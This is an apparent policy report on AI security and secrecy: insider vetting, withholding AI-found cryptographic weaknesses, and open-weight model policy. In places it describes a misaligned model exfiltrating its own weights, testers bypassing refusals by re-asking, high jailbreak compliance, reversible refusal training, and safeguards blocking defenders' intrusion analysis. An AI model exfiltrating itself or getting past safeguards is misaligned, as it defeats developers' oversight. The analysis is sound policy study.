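Even good vetting produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees work for a foreign intelligence service. If the company uses a check that catches 80 per cent of spies but also flags 5 per cent of innocent people, it will flag one or two spies and about 100 others. The company could reasonably investigate everyone flagged, but if it dismissed them all, it would lose about 60 innocent employees for each spy it removed.

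Excluding staff by nationality would be far more disruptive. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are four years old, and a first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, but they suggest that a strict ban on Chinese nationals could remove a large part of the research workforce.

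Those people would also take their knowledge elsewhere. The United States withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul argues for selective decoupling and thinks AI is best served by "some interaction between American and Chinese researchers". Selective rules would also suit the security problem, with strict checks for the few people who can copy weights and lighter ones for the rest.

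### Compartments and safety teams

Compartments reduce what a single spy can take, but they can also keep safety researchers from information they need. A researcher who tests for deception may have to run a version of the model without safeguards, record its internal activity, and know how the company trained it. If the training method is in another compartment, she may see that the model misbehaves but be unable to find out why. The problem is worse for outside evaluators because developers have already limited their access, partly to protect trade secrets.

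Supporters of strict security can reply that weak security can undo months of safety work, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to answer requests it had been trained to refuse. This argument is persuasive for safeguards, which would then exist only in the developer's version. It is less persuasive for knowledge, because a finding that a certain training method produces deceptive models remains useful after a theft. Security against spies also does not address the harm that a poorly understood model might cause inside the company's own systems.

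Researchers can use a model's weights without having a copy of them, and part of the conflict between security and open science comes from overlooking this. A developer can let researchers run experiments on guarded machines and receive the results, while logging each request and blocking downloads of the model. This is slower, and somebody has to approve experiments that the interface doesn't support. But it would let the developer admit more safety researchers, including foreign and outside ones, without creating more copies that a spy could steal. Limiting outgoing data would also make it harder for a misaligned model to send its own weights elsewhere, which is a goal the security and safety teams share.

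## Secrecy and the publication of research

A developer that guards its weights closely can still publish what its researchers discover. US policy has favoured open publication of basic research since 1985, and the government has few legal ways to stop a private company from publishing a discovery that the company funded itself. This became a practical problem on December 2, 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The agencies did not say which encryption was affected.

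### What the law can keep secret

President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after officials had worried for several years that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American university research. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, but not proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to classify it. Officials cannot fund a project as open research and then demand a veto over the paper unless a statute allows it.

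Export law has a matching exclusion for technology that results from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. They lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory that lets a sponsor hold back its findings may therefore need a licence before a foreign student can join the project.

Suppose a private company's unreleased model finds a faster way to break a common cipher. Directive 189 restrains officials who fund research, so it does not apply to work the company paid for. President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order does not cover the company's discovery, though it might if the company did the work under a government contract.

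The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. But the process starts with a patent application, so a company that never applies avoids it, and a mathematical method for breaking ciphers would be hard to patent anyway.

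The Atomic Energy Act goes further than other US secrecy laws because it treats information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material as secret from its creation, unless the government has declassified it. In 2001 the Energy Department used the Act to classify a laser method of enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately. An AI model that worked out a new nuclear bomb design would presumably create secret information on the developer's servers, perhaps before any employee had read it. Congress has not passed a similar law for information about ciphers or viruses.

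Even the nuclear rule is largely untested against publishers. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An order not to publish mathematics would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional, and no comparable statute would support it.

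That leaves export law, which could apply while the company keeps its result unpublished. Explaining a controlled method to a foreign employee would be a deemed export, and a much clearer case than the hosted access that Harvard Law Review examined, because the employee learns the method itself. Publication generally ends the control, though special rules apply to some encryption software. The government therefore has more power over a company that delays publication than over one that publishes at once.

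### The NSA and academic cryptographers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The next year an NSA employee privately warned an engineering society by letter that papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. Hellman presented his two students' papers himself at a conference that October to spare them the legal risk, and nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two private inventions, a cipher device and a voice scrambler, and withdrew both within months after the inventors protested.

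The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their papers to the agency, which could request changes but not require them. Some authors sent their papers, and others ignored the scheme without penalty. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on fast encryption software, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and one reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

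Export rules still treated encryption software as a munition when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. Bernstein got most of what he wanted but no binding appeals ruling. Legion's suit over Fable 5 ended in a similar way.

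Secrecy delayed public knowledge of one cryptographic discovery by about three years and of another by about 16. British intelligence had invented a version of public-key cryptography by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but academics published their own versions starting in 1976. IBM's designers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers that looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. They kept it secret after consulting the NSA, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique only around 1990.

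For those sixteen years or so, secrecy protected ciphers that the technique could break. It also kept outside designers from learning of the danger, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable. Few people outside governments worked on such problems in the 1970s, so it would be optimistic to expect a similar discovery to stay secret as long now that several companies have models that can do research mathematics.

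### The influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both. That December a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but omit the mutations and methods. The board had no power to compel the journals, and the government did not classify the work.

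Partial publication failed mainly because there was no system for deciding who should receive the full papers and sending them securely. Public health laboratories wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Export rules made it harder to create a distribution system, because details sent only to selected people do not count as published.

A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board reversed itself in March after reading revised manuscripts, voting 12 to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers had appeared in full by late June. The dispute delayed Fouchier's paper by most of a year. It also led influenza researchers to pause such experiments for a year, which gave governments time to write rules for funding them.

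Two teams had reached similar results by different methods at almost the same time, so suppressing one paper would not have kept the result secret for long. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper, but this is only mildly reassuring because few people have the skill to repeat the work.

### The discoveries announced on December 2, 2026

The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued the December 2 statement jointly. In consultation with the companies, they judged that the companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not identify the companies, the affected systems or the methods, and they cited no legal authority for withholding this information. The Paypers points out that the statement gives no specific timelines or technical requirements.

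Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers cannot fix them as they would a coding mistake. They do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist future quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They published neither the methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

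The companies therefore withheld the details after consulting the government, but it is unclear who had the final say. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, cites reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research before the public warning. A small, separate team was to do any further work in close coordination with the agency. As of December 4, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

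The companies' statement quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser as saying that "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as a sign that the companies were still testing. No known law would have forced them to stop. But in October Emil Michael had threatened uncooperative developers with export controls, so a government request carried some pressure.

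Agreeing to the request could also bring the companies' research under legal controls that did not previously apply. Research that a team does for the NSA may count as information produced for the government, which officials can classify. A company that accepts limits on publication for national security reasons also loses the exclusion from export controls that covers fundamental research.

Many people confused the unnamed weaknesses with four unrelated papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on November 30. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography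 research*. His remark is some support from a second government, but it does not show whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves.

The public still does not know which systems the weaknesses affect, how much easier they make an attack, whether the attack needs a quantum computer, or whether the two companies found the same thing. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

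The NSA's guidance gives only hints about the discovery. Matishak and Martin note that it accepts 3,072-bit RSA, a large version of a long-established method, as a stopgap for systems that nobody can upgrade yet. This suggests that the discovery does not break large RSA keys. The list of methods to remove is less informative because the NSA does not currently approve any of them for national security systems.

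Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. The people who know most about the discoveries seem to want a faster change than those deadlines require, although technology companies can also upgrade more easily than agencies.

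### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers who find a software flaw routinely tell the software's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the researchers publish the details after the patch or after a deadline, often 90 days. The companies also reported the December discoveries privately before announcing them, but those discoveries differ from this routine in other ways.

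| | A typical software flaw | The December discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The software's maker, then its users | Everyone who uses the affected cryptography |
| The remedy | A new patch | Existing standards that take years to install |
| What users learn | The affected product and version | That some cryptography is weaker than they thought |
| Date for publishing details | Usually fixed in advance | None announced |

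Without a deadline, a temporary delay can easily become permanent. Setting one gives a slow company a reason to act and lets everyone else know that they will eventually be able to check the claim.

Partial disclosure can also fail quickly. In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky and several large companies released patches for a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Kaminsky meant to withhold the details for about a month, but other experts worked them out in less than two weeks because the patches showed them where to look. The vague wording in December makes such guesses harder, but it also makes it harder for a hospital to decide which equipment to replace first.

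In one respect, the case for a long delay in publication is stronger for cryptography than for software flaws. Once users patch a program, publishing the flaw does little further harm. But intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages that they hope to read later, which CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes as "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Even if the whole internet upgraded to new encryption, publishing a method that decrypts the messages already copied would expose all those that are still sensitive.

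### What secrecy does to research

The lattice papers show what scientists can do with a published result. On November 16, two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of 21 researchers. The main result is a way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in roughly n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of each building block in the cipher. The number of steps grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, so larger blocks add less security than they thought.

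CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack does not threaten the two US standards built on such lattices. Those standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, and the new attack is far slower against them than the best known attacks. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even their weakest versions. Outsiders could check the attack, find its limits and tell people not to panic, which they cannot do for the December discoveries.

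Even two weeks of confidentiality caused problems. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a blog post and a link to the review group's website set off speculation that someone had broken encryption. Some experts complained that the lack of information caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

CIRG also wants AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies put into trying to break them. Cryptographers trust old ciphers largely because many people have tried and failed to break them. If companies reported failed attacks only to the NSA, public designers would lose this evidence that a cipher is strong.

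The lattice results came from an internal Claude model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they cannot repeat the search that produced them or find out how often the model failed. Public access does not guarantee replication either, because a company can withdraw a model at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, which about a hundred papers had used. It then restored access for researchers. In June 2026 scientists using Fable 5 lost access for more than two weeks because of government action.

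Companies had become more secretive well before the government asked them to be. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some "strategic" papers for six months. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the criteria also changed. The index does not separate business reasons for secrecy from security ones, but state secrecy is unlikely to explain much of the fall, since no known order required it.

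The effects of state secrecy are easier to isolate in older evidence. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. They also reduced the number of later inventions that built on it, and companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. This is good evidence that compulsory secrecy has lasting drawbacks, although machines and chemicals of the 1940s are only loosely comparable to software.

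Security policy can also make scientists more cautious than the law requires. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent in 2021 and 2022, after several years of federal investigations into researchers' ties to China. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and few respondents worked on AI. Still, AI research recruits heavily from China, so it has more to lose from such fears than most fields do.

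It would also be difficult to decide which results to restrict. In October, OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results worried some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The attacks are only a slight improvement, but a censor looking for papers about breaking codes would probably have let the refutation through. To catch it, officials would have to review a large part of theoretical computer science.

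### When withholding a result is justified

Suppose the withheld method let anyone with ordinary computers read bank traffic or forge software updates. Publication would give criminals the method immediately, while banks and hospitals might need years to replace their equipment. Defenders need to know only what to replace and what to replace it with, which they can be told without publishing the method. Science would lose little if the paper appeared a year late.

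Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a related argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They thought that publication often helps defenders of software because patches spread easily, but that it helps less where a remedy is slow to spread or does not exist. Combined with the precedents, this suggests four conditions for withholding a result:

1. The details would let people do serious harm that they could not do without them.
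2. Defenders can protect themselves without the details, or can get them through a channel that already exists.
3. The secret is likely to last until most defenders have acted.
4. Somebody sets a date for reviewing the decision, and an expert who gains nothing from secrecy has seen the evidence.

The third condition depends on how fast others make the same discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals find it at random, on average once every two years. The probability that nobody has found it after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/2). This is 78 per cent after six months, roughly the time until the middle of 2027, and 14 per cent after four years, close to the federal deadline at the end of 2030. Theft would shorten the period of secrecy further, and CBS News notes that any code-breaking methods the companies discover may be vulnerable to it.

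On the public evidence, the December discoveries probably meet the first condition, since the agencies thought them serious enough for an urgent warning. They partly meet the second, because organisations know which standards to adopt but not how urgently to replace each system. The third condition supports a delay of months much better than one of years, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a short time and warn in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The danger to recorded messages is a reason to wait longer, but only if nobody hostile finds the method first.

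The fourth condition is most clearly unmet. Neither the government nor the companies have announced a review date. The NSA has expertise, and it has put defence first in this case by urging everyone to upgrade. But it also reads foreign communications, and it has reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards while keeping the results secret. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two Democratic members of the House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies for a classified briefing. The briefing could provide some oversight if the members could bring in cryptographers from outside the NSA and set a date for deciding what to publish.

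## Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights, unlike keeping a discovery secret, cannot be undone, which makes open weights the hardest case for state control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two hosted models offline with a letter to one company. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. A letter could not have taken that model offline after the release, because anyone could already have copied the files.

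### What a developer gives up

Hosted-access controls, such as screening requests and closing accounts, depend on the developer's servers, which a person running open weights on a private machine never contacts. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a British government study from July 2026, warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

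Safeguards rarely hindered British testers when they examined two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused requests, mainly to reverse-engineer software, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 also helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

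US export law excludes published material, so the government has little legal control over open weights after their release. It also has almost no practical control over them by then, so any effective restriction has to come before release.

### What researchers and defenders gain

A researcher who uses a hosted model sees mainly its answers. With the weights, she can record the model's internal activity as it produces an answer, alter that activity to find out which parts cause a behaviour, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. UK AISI says some of its own safety research requires this kind of access. Other scientists can also repeat her experiments years later, because no company can change or withdraw their copy of the model.

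Researchers could get some of this access on secure computers without downloading the weights, but the developer would then choose which experiments to allow and would have a conflict of interest when an experiment might embarrass it.

Open weights can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the staff finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a ransomware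 gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct victims as well as attackers, but it is not enough to establish whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what is already possible with tools such as closed models, older open-weight models, search engines and textbooks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues assessed this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little research to say how much open models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

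R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. But ease of use and price both affect the amount of harm. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but cheap attempts still matter to a criminal who needs only one success among thousands of targets.

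Judging models by marginal risk can also mislead when releases come quickly. If each open model is only slightly better than the last, each release adds little risk, but ten together may add a great deal. A regulator who compared each release only with the previous one would never find a reason to act. It would help to also compare each new model with what was available a year earlier.

### US policy since 2024

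President Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, using marginal risk as its standard, said the government should not restrict them for now. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for federal help for open models, partly because the country whose models become global standards gains influence.

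The two documents recommended similar policies for different reasons. Evidence of serious misuse would have undermined the 2024 position, which rested on a lack of such evidence. Such evidence would not necessarily change the 2025 position, since open models could be both dangerous and strategically valuable.

On August 4, 2026, officials told AI companies at a closed-door meeting that the testing framework under Trump's June order would exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also states that the framework reportedly covers only closed-source models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending it to open models.

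*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption. These accounts seem to go back to the same meeting, so they are not five independent confirmations, and outsiders cannot check them against the unpublished framework. But Reuters reported the exemption again in November, and the White House told the agency that strong support for open weights was "clear and long-standing" policy. The reports are very probably right about August, but it is less certain that the exemption still stands.

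The exemption probably makes little difference to Chinese developers, who had no obvious reason to volunteer for an American test. CAISI can test their models anyway once the weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3. The exemption mainly affects American open-weight models, which lose a check before release. This check matters more for them than for hosted models, because a warning is of little use once the weights are public. If a test finds a danger in a hosted model after launch, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

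The exemption has probably mattered little so far, because American open-weight models are weaker than the best Chinese ones. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The exemption would matter much more if an American developer planned to release an open-weight model near the frontier.

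Officials have been less friendly to Chinese open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-November it had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The measure might also have applied to the government, which used an Alibaba model on one of its websites to search proposed federal regulations.

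### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between each day and the date they found for it.

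The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and treated an open model as level with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous, and more so when the scores are less certain. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

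Epoch thinks even these figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so the index cannot include them.

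UK AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack it had also used on Mythos Preview. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

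The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that the lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In the later test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

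It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. That is at the long end of the British range, but the two organisations used different tests. Epoch's estimate of the general lag has meanwhile grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. A government could reasonably plan for a lag of four to seven months, but should not assume the lag will stay constant.

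### What a 30-day delay achieves

Suppose an American developer has a hosted model ready, and a Chinese rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model four months later. If the American developer delays its public release by 30 days and its rival does not, the lag between the public releases shrinks from four months to three. The benefit to defenders depends on who has access to the model during those 30 days.

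| | No delay | Selected defenders first, public after 30 days | Government tests for 30 days, then selected defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders get the model | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 30 |
| The public gets the model | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 or later |
| Selected defenders' time before the open model | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| Everyone else's time before the open model | 120 days | 90 days | 90 days or less |

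The last column resembles the June order, which gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Defenders lose no time if officials test the model while the developer is still finishing it, but if testing delays a finished model, even trusted partners could wait up to 30 days.

None of these delays postpones the open model's release. If selected defenders get the hosted model first, they have a month in which criminals cannot use it against them, but everyone else loses a month to prepare for the open model. This is worthwhile if the hosted model's safeguards are weak enough for criminals to get real help from it, and if the selected defenders can protect people outside the programme.

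To meet the second condition, they must find flaws and also get fixes to people without access to the model. A browser maker that finds a flaw in the first week can write a fix and send it to users automatically, so those users are safer well before day 120. But a bank that spends the month repairing its own internal systems protects only itself and its customers.

Defenders also have to distribute fixes carefully. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. A software project that normally publishes its code changes immediately would need to hold security fixes back until the update was ready. A hospital with equipment that takes a year to replace cannot finish replacing it in 30 or 120 days, so it would do better to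 spend that time disconnecting vulnerable machines from the internet.

The example assumes that the timing of the American release doesn't affect the rival's. If the rival distils the American model, delaying the American release may delay the open model too. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. But because of the shutdown in June, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. That left little time for distillation to be central to K3, though Moonshot could have used it late in training.

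### The dispute over Chinese models

Supporters of open weights argue that American restrictions would leave China to supply the world's open models. Most governments, universities and startups cannot train a frontier model themselves, so they are likely to build on whichever open models are available, according to Just Security. If the United States restricted its own, they would turn to Chinese ones.

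Chinese models already have much of this market. They made up 41 per cent of downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American models, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. A congressional report in November found that 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report attributes this largely to price, according to the summary in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

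The OpenRouter figures are a poor guide to the whole economy because they exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own servers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb, one of the companies Congress investigated, says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

Sharma compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, where the supplier profits from the dependence it creates. The comparison is less convincing for model weights, since a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Beijing bans further releases. Customers are more likely to become dependent on new versions and on the cloud services that Chinese companies sell alongside them.

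Some evidence suggests that the models themselves carry risks. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test in which CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone does not explain the weakness. The institute suggests that the weakness may be deliberate, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Less effort on safety would explain the weakness equally well.

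Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. A published American model would also give Chinese companies and the Chinese military its full abilities without their having to distill it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions", in a letter that Microsoft and Palantir also signed and Anthropic declined to sign, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Both men's positions suit their companies, since open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

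This disagreement narrows when each release is judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available. If an American open model is no better than Kimi K3, publishing it gives China very little, and withholding it protects nobody. A much stronger model might win back users but would also give rivals and criminals new capabilities. A US ban on Chinese models might protect American companies from insecure code, but it would not stop foreign attackers from using them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

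### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any developer that claims the protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

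The release schedule addresses a weakness of American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them. Regular releases should also lower prices, because any cloud company could host the models and would have to compete with other hosts. They would also spread capability beyond the few companies that hold the best systems, without giving the government any say over how people use the models.

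The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. If the measured lag of Chinese open models is four months, an American developer would have to publish a model less than about four months old to beat them, and would probably still be selling it. If the lag is seven months, the developer could wait longer.

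The risk evaluation is the main safeguard and the main uncertainty. Evaluators would have to test the model both as the developer trained it and as an attacker might retrain it, and they could not correct a mistake after release. A strict evaluation might block every model strong enough to compete with China's, in which case the developers would keep their antitrust protection and the public would get nothing in return. If the evaluation were lenient, the schedule would put pressure on developers to publish.

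The exchange also makes legal protection for cooperation conditional on publication, and the two are better kept separate. Cooperation against theft, or on safety, benefits the public whether or not a company publishes anything. A developer that thought its next model too dangerous to release, even after evaluators had passed it, would have to publish it anyway or lose that protection.

The congressional report proposes a different way to get American open models. It would give qualified developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal customers, and lawful access to the outputs of frontier models for training. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably oppose that access, since it would let developers legally distill their products. The other measures would cost public money but would not require any company to publish a model it considered unsafe.

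## China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, and their government registers public AI services and now decides whether some AI researchers may travel abroad. British and EU officials, by contrast, oversee frontier models that come mostly from American companies.

| | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials say is threatened | Social stability, national security, control of Chinese technology | The public, from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Health, safety and fundamental rights; large-scale harm from the strongest models |
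| Who tests models | The company, under a national standard; the internet regulator checks | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer; the Commission may run its own tests |
| Who can stop a release | The regulator, for services offered to the public | Nobody, under any law specific to AI | No approval needed beforehand; the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Military use | State policy of drawing on civilian technology | Ministry of Defence policy | Outside the AI Act |
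| Open research | Support for open weights, limits on some researchers' travel | UK AISI publishes tools and some results | Exempt before release; lighter duties for most open models |

### How China registers AI services

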